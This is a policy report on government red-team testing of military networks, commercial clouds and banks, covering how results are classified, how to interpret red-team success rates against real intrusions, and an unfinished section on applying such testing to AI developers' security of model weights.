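A Pentagon red team can attack a military network once the official responsible for it agrees, but the Defense Department cannot give that permission for a company's network. In the weapons tests that GAO reviewed, testers could not attack one contractor's corporate network, even though the weapon relied on it. The problem grew as the department moved its data and office software into commercial clouds, computer systems that a company runs and rents to many customers.

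A cloud customer controls its own accounts, settings and data, while the provider controls the machines, the software that keeps customers apart and the systems its own administrators use. Large providers generally let customers run attack tests on their own accounts, within published rules. These tests can find a weak password or a careless setting, but they don't show whether someone who broke into the provider could reach the customer's data. In 2023, attackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read email at the State and Commerce departments. Tests of the departments' own accounts would probably not have revealed that the key was at risk.

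### The Pentagon's dispute with cloud providers

The test office, DOT&E, raised the problem in its report for fiscal 2020. The department was planning to use commercial clouds for its office software, including some that handled classified data. According to MeriTalk, DOT&E considered it critical to run realistic attacks on the cloud and its hosting infrastructure, which would require agreements. Nextgov/FCW's *DOD's testing chief wants cloud contracts to allow for more security checks* (2022) reports that a year later DOT&E recommended renegotiating the contracts.

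In fiscal 2022, DOT&E reported that existing contracts did not let the department independently assess infrastructure owned by cloud vendors. The department therefore could not fully judge the security of the clouds or of the missions that depended on them. DOT&E was also trying a cooperative approach with Amazon Web Services. DOT&E and Amazon planned to assess cloud infrastructure and to hold events where military and Amazon defenders would learn about each other's sensors and methods.

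In December 2022, Congress used section 1553 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023 to direct the defense secretary to consult industry and adopt a policy and plan for testing commercial clouds that hold classified data. According to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2023 National Defense Authorization Act*, future contracts for these clouds had to permit "independent, threat-realistic assessments" of the provider's infrastructure. An analyst quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *NDAA’s cloud cyber-testing provision marks another hefty DOD compliance lift, analyst says* (2023) thought compliance could take a massive effort. The text that GovWin IQ quotes is narrower than Nextgov/FCW's description, which applied the provision to all of the department's cloud contracts.

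This requirement applies to the defense secretary. A company has to admit a red team only if its contract requires it. In the same month, the department awarded the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contracts to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. DOT&E wrote in fiscal 2023 that both the contracts and recent legislation required realistic tests of the providers' infrastructure, but that limited access had still prevented independent assessments. It did not quote the contract terms or explain why the providers could still limit access.

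DOT&E completed two assessments that year of one provider's zero trust environment. Inside Defense also reported a plan for NSA red teams to attack cloud vendors' zero trust products. A provider can probably accept tests like these more easily because it can set up an environment for the military without exposing the systems that serve its other customers.

The Joint Interoperability Test Command, a Defense Department testing organization, conducted the first operational test under section 1553 between April and June 2024, according to DOT&E's *Digital Modernization Strategy (DMS)*. The command assessed the cloud infrastructure of DoD365-Sec, which provides Microsoft office software on the department's secret-level network. DOT&E approved the plan and observed the test.

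Yet in its chapter on the Cyber Assessment Program for the same year, DOT&E complained that the department was storing more critical data in commercial clouds "without conducting its own threat-realistic assessments". DOT&E may have meant the many clouds that nobody had tested. The DoD365-Sec test may also have left out systems that only Microsoft operates, since DOT&E was still asking for tests of the parts that companies run. The public account isn't detailed enough to confirm either explanation, and DOT&E put the test results in a classified report in December 2024. DOT&E also lists 2024 reports on the Navy's Flank Speed environment and on Oracle's cloud infrastructure, so the department was testing some clouds, but it's unclear from the titles how much access the testers had.

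Problems within the Defense Department also hindered testing. The office running DoD365-Sec had canceled an early operational assessment because it decided not to test the service before putting it into use. In August 2025, the Joint Interoperability Test Command assessed a version of the software for sensitive unclassified data, but DOT&E was too short of staff to observe that test. The test also appears to fall outside section 1553, which covers only classified data.

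DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report, published in March 2026, no longer recommended testing secure clouds under section 1553. Its chapters on office software and the Cyber Assessment Program also no longer mentioned difficulty getting access to vendors' infrastructure. These omissions are weak evidence that the providers became more cooperative, because DOT&E may have followed the issue less closely after its staff was cut. The report still warned that the military was concentrating the cyber risks of several missions on shared infrastructure, and that test teams needed more expertise in cloud systems.

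### Why companies object

A provider's best reason for refusing a government red team test is the risk to its other customers. If a red team took over an administrator's account on a shared system, it might be able to read a hospital's records or a foreign company's email. Those customers never agreed to the test, and the provider may have promised them that nobody would have this access. The objection is weaker for classified clouds, which providers usually keep on separate infrastructure, though these may run much of the same software as the shared systems.

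Testing could also cause outages. An accident like the scans that shut down parts of some weapons could interrupt thousands of businesses, and the provider would want to know who would pay for the damage. A contract could limit liability, but compensating customers for lost business or leaked private data would be hard.

Providers also want to protect trade secrets. DOT&E has asked them for detailed technical data about their security technology, personnel and processes, which would be valuable to a competitor. A list of unrepaired flaws would be even more useful to a foreign intelligence service. The concern is reasonable, though the government already handles contractors' secrets in other weapons programs.

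The government's main argument is that a foreign attacker will not respect the limits in a contract. If that attacker can reach military data through a provider, the department needs to know before a war. Large providers have their own red teams, but without an independent test the department has to rely on the provider's account of what those teams found.

FedRAMP, the civilian approval process for cloud services, doesn't fully solve this problem. The U.S. Code allows it to use an independent service to check the quality of the security materials that cloud providers supply. This check can reveal missing or misleading evidence, but it is not a realistic attack by the government.

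DOT&E has proposed that military and company red teams work together, which would reduce some of these risks. The company's staff could stop an attack that was about to affect another customer, and the two teams could try dangerous techniques on a copy of the system first. Joint work would be good for finding technical flaws but less useful for measuring whether the company's defenders notice an intruder, unless the company kept the test secret from them.

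### How financial regulators arrange attacks on banks

Testing banks raises many of the same problems, since they hold private data and an outage could harm millions of people. The Bank of England launched a testing scheme called CBEST in 2014. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires some financial firms to undergo similar tests. In both schemes, private testers usually carry out the attack and a public authority supervises it.

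| | CBEST | EU act |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the firms | UK financial regulators | The responsible financial authorities |
| Who picks the targets | The firm proposes important services and the systems behind them, and the regulators agree on the scope | The firm proposes critical functions and systems, and the authority approves the scope |
| Who supplies threat intelligence | An accredited company, with some government input | A provider from outside the firm |
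| Who attacks | An accredited testing company | Outside testers, or the firm's own testers under certain conditions |
| Who sees the results | The firm and its regulators | The firm and its testers, while the authority receives a summary and the repair plan |

The intelligence provider first studies who might attack the firm and how. It may look for exposed systems or information about employees that would help with phishing. The testers turn this research into attack scenarios and try them on the firm's live systems. A small control group inside the firm knows about the test and can stop it, but the ordinary defenders do not know. Afterward the firm plans repairs, and its supervisors can check whether it makes them.

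The EU rules require an attack phase of at least 12 weeks, which is about as long as CISA's two published tests of infrastructure operators and much longer than an ordinary Pentagon exercise. The testers and defenders then review the attack together so the defenders can learn what they missed. Firms normally have to repeat the test every three years, though the authority can change the interval.

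These arrangements answer some of the cloud providers' objections. Government employees do not need to enter the company's systems, and the company can hold the testers to a confidentiality agreement. But the company usually pays the testers, who may want to be hired again, and it knows better than the regulator where its weakest systems are. Accrediting the testers and having officials approve the targets should limit this conflict of interest, but probably don't remove it.

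The EU act also requires a financial firm's contract for a critical service, such as cloud hosting, to make the provider cooperate with the tests. If a test could harm the provider's other customers or expose their data, the provider and the firm can agree to a pooled test, in which the provider hires an outside tester and one financial firm directs the test on behalf of several. Pooling is a good way to address the risk to other customers, and it spares a large provider a separate test for every bank it serves. The Pentagon and civilian agencies could try something similar with the providers they share.

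UK regulators publish summaries of CBEST findings without naming the firms. The summaries have described weak passwords, excessive access rights, badly configured or outdated systems, gaps in detecting attacks, and staff who were tricked into giving access. US red teams found many of the same weaknesses in military and civilian networks. The summaries mainly describe types of weakness, so they are poor evidence of whether banks are better defended than government agencies. The EU act's first three-year cycle will not end until 2028, and it is too early to judge how much its tests have improved security.

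### Four sources of access

A government test of a company's network, like a bug bounty, needs a clear legal basis. The main options are the company's consent, a contract, a regulator's authority over companies it licenses, and a statute.

| Source of access | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | CISA's tests of infrastructure operators | The company can refuse or exclude important systems |
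| Contract | The Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability | It covers only the systems in the contract, and the buyer has to enforce it |
| License | CBEST tests of supervised financial firms | It depends on a regulator with real power over the industry |
| Statute | The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act | Officials still have to agree on the details of each test |

Companies usually cooperate best when they consent to a test, because they want it and can provide people to help. However, as with CISA's tests of infrastructure operators, the companies with the poorest security may never volunteer.

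A contract gives the government the most leverage before the government depends on the service, because a threat to leave is much less credible once a department has moved its email and data to one provider. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E assessed an outsourced Air Force IT service after the first bases had started using it but before the rest of the department did. The findings informed the commander's decision to approve the expansion.

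A regulator's leverage lasts longer than a customer's. A bank needs permission to operate, and its supervisors can keep asking about a weakness until the bank repairs it. CBEST depends heavily on this relationship. The Pentagon is a customer of cloud providers, has no general power to regulate them, and issues them no comparable license.

The EU act combines several of these sources. It places a legal duty on financial firms, uses their existing regulators to oversee the tests, and extends the duty to cloud providers through contracts. Section 1553 relies on the defense secretary to write the policy, negotiate the contracts and insist on the tests. DOT&E can publicly criticize the department for not testing a cloud, but it can't penalize a provider for refusing access. This may be one reason DOT&E was still complaining in fiscal 2024, more than a year after the law and the main cloud contracts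 first called for such tests.

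## What is published and what stays classified

Public criticism is one of the few tools the Pentagon's test office has, and it works only if the office can publish what testers found. But the government withholds most detailed red-team results. It classifies some, which limits them to people with a security clearance, and marks others as controlled unclassified information (CUI), which isn't secret but is still restricted.

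### Who can read what

| Document | Main readers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Classified report on a weapon or command | The system's owners, senior defense officials and sometimes Congress | Unknown to outsiders |
| Classified briefing | Members of Congress | Unknown to outsiders |
| Controlled edition of the fiscal 2021 annual report | Congress and government personnel | Classified details |
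| Public annual report | Anyone | Most cyber results for individual weapons and commands |
| GAO's 2018 report on weapons | Anyone | The names of the weapons and of the test reports |
| CISA red-team advisory | Anyone | The name of the tested organization |

The test office, DOT&E, uses the word "published" even for reports the public can't read. In 2017, for example, it "published" two classified reports on cybersecurity.

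The F-22A fighter's entry in DOT&E's fiscal 2025 annual report is typical of how the office divides its findings. DOT&E states publicly that a recent upgrade is "not operationally suitable" and that Air Force maintainers rely on the manufacturer's staff to diagnose hardware failures. But for the cyber survivability of the aircraft's transponder and its Link 16 data link, it refers readers to a classified report from February 2025. The public entry therefore doesn't disclose whether an enemy could manipulate the transponder's messages to make the F-22A look hostile.

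Air Force testers completed two adversarial assessments of the KC-46A tanker in December 2024, and the Air Force then issued a cybersecurity report. DOT&E's annual report omits the findings, but DOT&E plans to publish its own assessment once operational testing ends. That testing began in 2019 and can't finish until Boeing upgrades the refueling equipment.

GAO's 2018 report described attacks in detail but did not name the weapons. GAO wrote that in some cases it was "deliberately vague" so that readers could not identify particular systems. It used drawings of fictitious weapons to illustrate some points, and the Defense Department reviewed the report and cleared it for release. GAO promised Congress a classified briefing. Without the names, outsiders can't find out whether a program that had fixed only 1 of 20 known vulnerabilities ever fixed the rest.

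CISA leaves out the name of the organization it tested but describes the attack in enough detail for other defenders to look for the same weaknesses. Public reports rarely include both the name and the attack, though the Interior Department's inspector general published both.

### How the public report changed

The annual report was missing from the Pentagon's public website when the F-35 was still a $300 billion program, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Reporters and the public could request a printed copy or pay a trade publisher for electronic access. Thomas Christie, a former director of the test office, wanted the reports back on the website to help hold weapons programs accountable.

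In its public cybersecurity chapter for fiscal 2016, DOT&E listed every system that had a cyber test that year, from the F-35 to a plant for destroying chemical weapons, but it put further details in a classified report. The fiscal 2025 chapter on the Cyber Assessment Program has no such list, though some of the names appear in the entries on individual programs.

In 2018 the watchdog group POGO wrote to the office's director about reports that he might issue that year's edition only in classified form. His office denied the reports. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns* (2021) reported that the office would issue two editions for fiscal 2021, a public one and a controlled one. Raymond O'Toole, the acting director, said that Congress and the defense secretary needed details that "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands".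 Pentagon lawyers had told him that the controlled edition alone would meet the legal duty to produce an unclassified report, but he accepted that issuing only that edition would not meet the spirit of the law.

The public edition, released in January 2022, omitted information on 22 programs, according to Breaking Defense's *New Pentagon report censors details on weapons programs’ performance, flaws* (2022). Some of the missing material concerned shortfalls in the Pentagon's cybersecurity testing facilities, but much of it had no obvious connection to cyberattacks. For example, the office removed its assessment of the Marine Corps' CH-53K helicopter, although earlier editions had examined the aircraft's gearbox and rotor problems in detail.

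House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022) found that the public edition also omitted the suppliers of a type of rifle ammunition, whom the office had named a year earlier, and details of an F-35 engine shortage that officials had discussed in public testimony. Breaking Defense (2022) found that the controlled edition was much like the public reports of earlier years. Even the list of weapons the F-35 could carry, which anyone could look up online, was marked as controlled unclassified information. Inside Defense reported that POGO had obtained and released the controlled edition.

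O'Toole said the military services, not his office, decided what information was controlled, and he warned that readers would find information on one program that was missing for another. The services, which buy the weapons, could therefore limit what the public learned about their own failures. The House Democrats asked the department to identify who had made each marking and to justify it.

The office returned to a single public edition in January 2023. Its new director, Nickolas Guertin, still defended the earlier use of two editions, saying it had let the office be more open with Congress and the department, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023). That would be a good reason for a controlled edition if it contained much more than the old public reports, but the fiscal 2021 one apparently did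 not.

The controlled edition probably removed less public information about red-team results, since little had been published before. In the public chapter on the Cyber Assessment Program for fiscal 2021, DOT&E still criticized the department's defenses and exercises. It summarized seven years of exercises without giving a success rate, but it had not given one in earlier years either.

Disputes over secrecy have continued. The test office later completed its most complete evaluation of the F-35 and classified the report, but left open the possibility of an unclassified summary, according to Capaccio. In 2026 the Pentagon blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35, saying it contained CUI, according to American Machinist's *Pentagon Blocks Release of F-35 Report*.

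### The case for secrecy

O'Toole's concern about adversaries is more convincing for cyber flaws than for most of what the controlled edition hid. An enemy who reads about a helicopter's faulty gearbox can do little to make it fail, but one who learns that a weapon still has its default password may be able to use that password the same day. Some programs also leave known flaws open for years. The Navy has long worried about what the annual report reveals, and in DOT&E's *Service Comments* it welcomed the two editions as a way to reduce the risk of disclosing critical information.

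This reason for secrecy weakens once a program has repaired the flaw. GAO noted that vulnerabilities found during development may no longer exist when a weapon enters service. The department could publish more about old flaws once testers have verified the repairs, provided no other system has the same problem.

Secrecy may also make the tested organizations more candid and cooperative. Commanders decide how much disruption a red team may cause during their exercises, and infrastructure operators can decline a CISA test. Both might be less willing to take part if a bad result could end up in the news. CISA leaves out names, which makes sense for volunteers, but there is less reason to do so for federal agencies, which can't refuse its tests.

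A detailed account of a test can also expose methods. Pentagon planners use intelligence about real attackers to design some tests, so describing one closely could reveal what US agencies know about those attackers. Defenders could also learn to recognize the red team's tools without getting better at detecting real intruders. CISA has still published a great deal about its tests, but many of the techniques it described were already well known, and the Pentagon's most advanced teams probably have more to keep secret.

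### The case for disclosure

Mandy Smithberger of POGO told Breaking Defense that public exposure was "often essential" to getting major deficiencies fixed. Private reporting clearly wasn't enough for the program that fixed 1 of 20 vulnerabilities, but it may have been enough for the command that finished its repairs within 60 days. Neither case shows whether publicity would have led to more or faster repairs.

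People outside the government can also check published results, which they can't do with a classified report. Published details have exposed mistakes by the people reporting them, as in GAO's 1996 report and one of CISA's advisories. The House Democrats argued that excessive CUI markings made it harder for taxpayers to judge weapons and for Congress to address problems.

Publication also lets other organizations learn from a test without going through one. A company that reads CISA's advisories can check its servers for the setting that let the red team take over two operators' domains, even if it doesn't know who the operators were.

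In a letter that appears in R Street Institute's *Coalition to Pentagon*, a coalition of advocacy groups proposed deciding what to publish by separating information an adversary could exploit from information that is merely inconvenient because it casts doubt on a weapon's effectiveness. This distinction works well for an engine shortage or a helicopter's reliability, but it is harder to apply to a cyber flaw, which is often both exploitable and inconvenient.

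Statistics are safer to publish. DOT&E could have published the share of red teams that reached their objectives across the seven years of exercises it reviewed in fiscal 2021. An enemy could not have learned from an average over so many exercises how to attack any of the commands, or which ones were weakest. The main exception would be a rate close to 100%, which would suggest that nearly every command was vulnerable. But DOT&E had already written that red teams "routinely" got into the department's networks, so even that figure might not have revealed much.

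### Secrecy inside the government

Secrecy also makes the tests less realistic. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E's assessment teams could not fully imitate advanced adversaries because the intelligence on those adversaries was highly classified. A year earlier, DOT&E had attributed part of the problem to difficulties sharing information from several communities within the department. It was working with the Defense Intelligence Agency and other intelligence organizations to improve sharing, though these agencies have good reason to protect their sources.

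Programs are also slow to learn about flaws found elsewhere. In 2018 GAO listed difficulty sharing vulnerability information among the barriers to better weapons security. One program could therefore repeat a mistake that testers had already found in another. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E was still working on ways for red teams to share findings across the services. It also found deficiencies in the channels for reporting incidents on highly classified or sensitive networks. Classification is probably not the only cause, since the services also have separate red teams and reporting systems.

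### Which results reach the public

The published results are not a random sample of the tests. GAO reviewed selected weapons and then chose examples it could describe without identifying the weapons. CISA has published detailed accounts of only a few red-team tests. It probably favors those in which the team got far into the network, because other defenders would learn less from a test that ended at the first firewall.

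DOT&E may be more likely to name a command when the results are good. It named Transportation Command for stopping a red team in fiscal 2014 and Strategic Command for improving its defenses in fiscal 2025. The fiscal 2025 chapter on the Cyber Assessment Program names no command that a red team defeated. DOT&E also says that six assessments of the Joint Fires Network, a priority for Indo-Pacific Command, helped the network's developers fix problems early, but it does not say how many problems there were or how severe they were.

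Choices about what to release could make defenses look worse in one publication and better in another, so combining the published cases would not produce a reliable success rate.

### Statistics the public can't calculate

For recent years, the public record does not contain the numbers needed to calculate:

- how often Pentagon red teams reached their objectives, either overall or at each threat tier
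- what share of their intrusions defenders detected, and the typical dwell time
- what share of tested weapons had mission-critical vulnerabilities
- what share of the flaws programs and commands fixed, and how long the repairs took
- how often CISA's testers got in or achieved domain compromise

The closest public figure for weapons is the number of systems DOT&E rated survivable, which was 6 of 12 in fiscal 2025 and 40 of 132 (30%) over the previous nine years. These ratings combine cyberattacks with other threats, such as missiles and electronic attack. DOT&E wrote that the other six systems in fiscal 2025 fell short "primarily due to vulnerabilities in contested cyberspace", but it did not say how many of them would have passed without those vulnerabilities.

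The rise from 30% to 50% is also weak evidence of progress. If each system still had a 30% chance of being survivable, a group of 12 would include at least six survivable ones about one time in eight. The systems differ from year to year too, and a truck and a satellite network face different attacks.

A useful public success rate would require the number of tests, a consistent definition of success and the attacker's skill level, and it would have to include tests in which the red team failed. It would not require naming the weapons or commands. GAO's 1996 totals for DISA's attacks were useful without separate results for each site.

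## What red-team success rates say about real attackers

When a red team gets into a system, reports on the test often conclude that a hostile state could get in too, and sometimes that one probably will. The first conclusion is usually sound if the attack did not depend on help that a real attacker would lack. The second needs evidence about the attacker's intentions, which a red-team test can't provide.

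Two tests that CISA ran at the same time and described in August 2026 show how much a success rate alone can leave out. The volunteers were a government-sector organization and a water utility. The methods were nearly identical, according to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). Paganini's *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (2026) reports that the team achieved full domain compromise at both, so its success rate was two out of two.

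*Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated* (Starks, 2026) reports that the defenders performed very differently. At the government organization, the red team sent phishing emails from an internal address, took over several workstations and reached sensitive business systems without anyone noticing. The team read the security staff's email and saw that they had received alerts about its activity but had not responded. Thousands of false alarms, some with higher severity ratings, had obscured the real ones.

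At the water utility, three users clicked on a malicious link, and security staff quarantined their workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The team tried another approach with help from trusted agents, the utility staff who knew about the test, and the defenders stopped that too. The trusted agents then gave the team a machine with the access it would have had if nobody had caught it. From there the team got into business systems, cloud services and a server that controls access to the industrial equipment. The defenders detected the team on that server and isolated the system.

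The first test is good evidence that an attacker who could obtain or imitate an internal email address could take over the government organization unnoticed. The second is evidence only that an attacker who kept control of a workstation could have taken over the utility's domain. The defenders had just prevented the red team from keeping that control, although a real attacker could have come back a month later with a more convincing email.

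### Help and handicaps

Test conditions can make a network look either more or less vulnerable than it would be to a real attacker.

| Condition of the test | Effect on the apparent danger | What limits the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The team receives inside information | Overstates it | A spy may have stolen the same documents |
| The team receives an account or a machine | Overstates it | Phishing often provides similar access |
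| The team has no fear of punishment | Overstates it | A state's hackers abroad are hard to arrest |
| Officials select the targets | Overstates it if they pick weak systems | Attackers also select their targets |
| The test lasts days or weeks | Understates it | Extra time adds little if a default password works |
| The rules bar some networks and methods | Understates it | The permitted routes may be enough |
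| The team has weaker tools than a leading state | Understates it | Basic tools work against many networks |
| The team can't tamper with a supplier's products | Understates it | Few attackers can do this either |

The help a red team gets and the handicaps it works under matter in different cases, so they don't simply cancel out. If the team succeeds, it did so despite its handicaps, and the main question is whether it needed the help. The handicaps matter when a team fails even with help, because the main question then is whether a real attacker would have had more time, better tools or another route.

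The best way to judge whether a red team's success depended on help is to look at each step of the attack separately. A team needs no help to look up a default password. A team that starts from a borrowed account, however, has skipped the step of getting one, so its success applies only to attackers who could get such an account some other way. Judging each step separately addresses much of the program officials' complaint about realism because it identifies which parts of a result depend on help.

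Fear of punishment is harder to assess. A red team that sets off an alarm can write down what happened and continue, but a spy who does so might lose months of work and reveal a valuable tool. Some states may still accept that risk. GAO cited 2017 testimony by the Director of National Intelligence that some adversaries were still not deterred from reconnaissance, espionage and even attacks in cyberspace.

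Target selection matters mainly when test results are used to make claims about systems in general. If officials mostly test networks they already suspect are weak, a 90% success rate could be accurate for those networks but far too high for the rest.

### How much one result should change a judgment

A red team that nearly always gets in does little to show which networks are better defended. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a red team can break into 95 of 100 weak networks and 60 of 100 strong ones. Of the 155 networks it breaks into, 60 would be strong.

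| | Weak networks | Strong networks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red team gets in | 95 | 60 | 155 |
| The defenders keep it out | 5 | 40 | 45 |

Before a test, a network is equally likely to be weak or strong. If the team gets in, the chance that the network is weak rises only to 95 in 155, or 61%. If the team fails, the chance that the network is strong rises to 40 in 45, or 89%. A failure is much more informative because teams rarely fail against weak networks. It would take four or five independent successes to shift the odds as far toward "weak" as one failure shifts them toward "strong".

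The result depends on the attacker's skill. Suppose a less capable or more hurried team gets into only 60% of the weak networks and 10% of the strong ones. A success raises the chance that the network is weak to 60 in 70, or 86%, while a failure raises the chance that it is strong to only 90 in 130, or 69%. A failure by such a team is therefore only mildly reassuring, even though a success is worrying.

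Two combatant commands resisted red teams in fiscal 2022. This is strong evidence that their headquarters were unusually well defended if the teams were capable and made a serious attempt, but much weaker evidence if the teams had only a week and simple tools. DOT&E did not publish how capable the teams were, how long they had or what tools they used.

The conclusion also depends on what share of the networks are weak to begin with. If 80% are weak and the more capable team fails against one of the networks, the chance that this network is strong is 67%, not 89%. Interpreting a test result this way requires an estimate of that share, and the public record is a poor basis for one.

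### Ten tests without a breach

A series of failed attacks is more reassuring than one, but a short series can't rule out a high breach rate. If a red team has a chance *p* of getting into a network in each test, and the tests are independent, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%. At any higher breach rate, ten failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so 26% is the 95% upper confidence bound on the breach rate. The true rate may be far lower, but ten tests are too few to show that. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 tests without a breach, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

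The same method applies to successes. CISA compromised the domain in both tests in the August 2026 account. Even if both count as full successes, they are compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%.

Red-team tests are also rarely independent of one another. Ten visits by one team with the same tools may provide little more evidence than two or three, because whatever stopped the team the first time will probably stop it again. Networks change between visits, so older results may no longer apply.

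An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting in at least once. A low breach rate per test can therefore still mean a high risk over several years.

### Why time to break in is a poor metric

GAO cites a nine-second password guess and a one-hour break-in, but such times are hard to compare. One team may start its clock after weeks of reading design documents, while another may start knowing only the system's name. A faster break-in one year could mean that the defenses got worse, or only that the team was more experienced.

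Most improvements in break-in time are too small to matter to a patient attacker, as a test official told GAO. If the password guessed in nine seconds had taken 3,600 times as long, an attacker would still have needed only nine hours. A break-in time also covers only one route into a system and doesn't show how many others exist.

Timing becomes useful once the defenders have something to detect. A safe's rating in minutes matters because a guard will eventually come past, and so do the water utility's response times of 2, 10 and 20 minutes. Those responses were fast enough if the red team needed an hour to spread from the first workstation, but too slow if it needed one minute. A useful report would give both the time the red team needed to spread and the time the defenders took to respond, along with how many attacks the defenders missed entirely.

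### Real intrusions for comparison

If red-team tests are realistic, intrusions by real attackers should resemble them. The table compares CISA's SILENTSHIELD test of a civilian agency with three intrusions into government networks.

| | SILENTSHIELD test, 2023 | Civilian agency, 2024 | State Army National Guard, 2024 | Pentagon personnel records, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Unpatched web server, and phishing | Unpatched GeoServer | Unclear | Flaw in a file-sharing system |
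| Time inside | Almost five months | Three weeks | About nine months | About nine months |
| How it came to light | The team announced itself | Security software flagged a file | Unclear | The data center found the flaw |
| Intruder | CISA | Unidentified | Chinese state-backed group | Unidentified |

The civilian agency's case is the best documented. In a 2025 advisory, CISA describes how attackers got into a large agency on July 11, 2024, through a flaw in GeoServer, a program for sharing maps and other geographic data. The flaw had become public 11 days earlier. The attackers installed web shells, scanned the internal network and guessed passwords. They moved from the GeoServer machine to a web server and then to a database server. They relied mainly on tools that anyone could download and tried to exploit a Linux flaw from 2016.

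On July 15, security software on the first server detected one of these tools, but nobody at the agency saw the alert. The web server had no such software. On July 24, the attackers used the same flaw to enter a second GeoServer machine. The agency noticed the intrusion a week later, when the software flagged a suspicious file on the database server and further alerts followed.

A compliance audit would probably not have faulted the agency for leaving the second machine unpatched, because the deadline for fixing the flaw had not passed when the second break-in occurred. CISA had set that deadline on July 15, when it added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. The agency's response plan was a clearer failing. It had no procedure for bringing in outside help, and staff had not tested it for a long time. CISA at first could not get remote access to the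 agency's central log tool, and had to wait for a change-control board before installing its own monitoring software.

This intrusion has a lot in common with the SILENTSHIELD test. Both began with a known flaw in an internet-facing server, and both agencies missed a chance to catch the intruder. The agency in the 2024 intrusion overlooked an alert, and the one in the test did not thoroughly investigate the servers affected by the first break-in. CISA's team deliberately copied techniques that real attackers were known to use, so the similar entry method is partly a result of the test's design. The similar detection failures are better evidence that the test reflects real intrusions, because CISA did not control how the agency's staff behaved.

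The real attackers were caught much sooner, possibly because they were less careful. CISA's team disguised its programs as legitimate software and avoided reusing file names. The real attackers looked up the domain's administrators, but CISA does not report that they took over the domain. A skilled red team's success can therefore overstate what a typical criminal would achieve, even if a leading intelligence service could do more.

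The red team also made detection easier in some ways. It left system logs in place, which a careful spy might have deleted. A bug also caused one of its programs to send 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in an afternoon, and the agency's tools did not classify it as abnormal. The defenders had more evidence than a careful intruder would normally leave, which strengthens the finding that detection was weak.

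Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, is the kind of attacker that red teams find hardest to imitate. According to a Department of Homeland Security memo described in Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hacks into National Guard systems a 'serious escalation,' experts warn* (2025), the group "extensively compromised" one state's Army National Guard network between March and December 2024. It took administrators' credentials, network diagrams and personal information about service members. It also collected data traffic between that network and its counterparts in every other state and at least four territories.

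The memo warned that the group could use this stolen data to break into other Guard units. Red teams had demonstrated the same danger by using access at one organization to enter another. But the memo is not evidence that the group got into the other states' networks.

It is unclear how Salt Typhoon got in. The group had breached several telephone companies, including AT&T, which won a contract in 2022 to modernize the Army Guard's internal network. Defense One reported that it was unknown whether the intrusion came through any part of that network. If so, the attackers went through a private company's systems, which government red teams usually need the company's permission to test.

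The Pentagon personnel breach lasted about as long. A defense official told ABC News that "a small number of unauthorized users" had access to personal information at the Defense Manpower Data Center from October 2025 to July 2026 (*Pentagon breach exposed sensitive data on nearly 3 million people*, 2026). The breach affected 2.76 million living people and 294,000 who had died. *Pentagon personnel database breach exposes personal data of millions* (Cluley, 2026) reports that the flaw was in a file-sharing system. *Pentagon personnel breach — undetected for months — renews cyber standard scrutiny* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the access went undiscovered for roughly nine months.

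This is strong evidence of poor detection in an important Pentagon system, but it may be weak evidence about hostile states, because "unauthorized users" could mean foreign spies, criminals or employees who opened files they had no right to see. The official said there was no evidence so far that anyone had misused the data, but a spy who kept it for intelligence work might leave none.

These cases show that intruders have used ordinary flaws to enter government networks and stayed for weeks or months, as red teams had shown was possible. They can't show whether real intruders usually stay longer than red teams, because a red team's stay ends with the test and a real intrusion is counted only after someone finds it. The longest real intrusions may still be going on. The cases also leave out failed attacks, so they can't provide a real-world success rate to compare with the red teams'.

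### The chance of an attack

The probability of a breach depends both on how likely someone is to attack and on how likely the attack is to succeed. A red team's success rate, even if perfectly realistic, estimates only the second. Suppose an attacker who tried to enter a network would succeed 90% of the time. The chance of a breach this year would be 1.8% if the chance of an attempt were 2%, and 72% if it were 80%, but the red team would have the same success rate in both cases.

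Under GAO's definition, cyber risk depends on a system's vulnerabilities, the consequences of an attack, and the threat, which includes the attacker's intent and capabilities. A red team finds vulnerabilities and can measure some of the consequences if the rules allow. It assumes a level of capability when it chooses which attacker to imitate. It learns nothing about real attackers' intent, because its operators attack the systems they are assigned.

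Evidence about attackers' intent has to come from sources other than red-team results, such as intelligence on a foreign government's plans, earlier intrusions at similar organizations or, as at OPM, the value of the data a network holds.

An attacker's intent is especially hard to judge when the target is a weapon. A state that found a way to disable a missile or an aircraft would have good reason to save it for a war, since using it earlier would prompt a repair. Years of peace without such an attack would therefore be weak evidence that no state could carry one out. GAO wrote in 2018 that some advanced attackers had well-funded units positioning themselves to undermine US capabilities.

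## What the record suggests for government testing of AI developers

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden tampering in AI systems, recommends that the US government pay for regular red-team exercises at the leading AI companies and argues that this has clear historical precedent. The tests of weapons and military networks are a useful precedent, but they support some parts of the proposal much better than others.

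### What governments test now

Governments mostly test AI models, not the companies that build them. Testing a model can show whether it would help someone break into a computer, but not whether a spy could steal the model.

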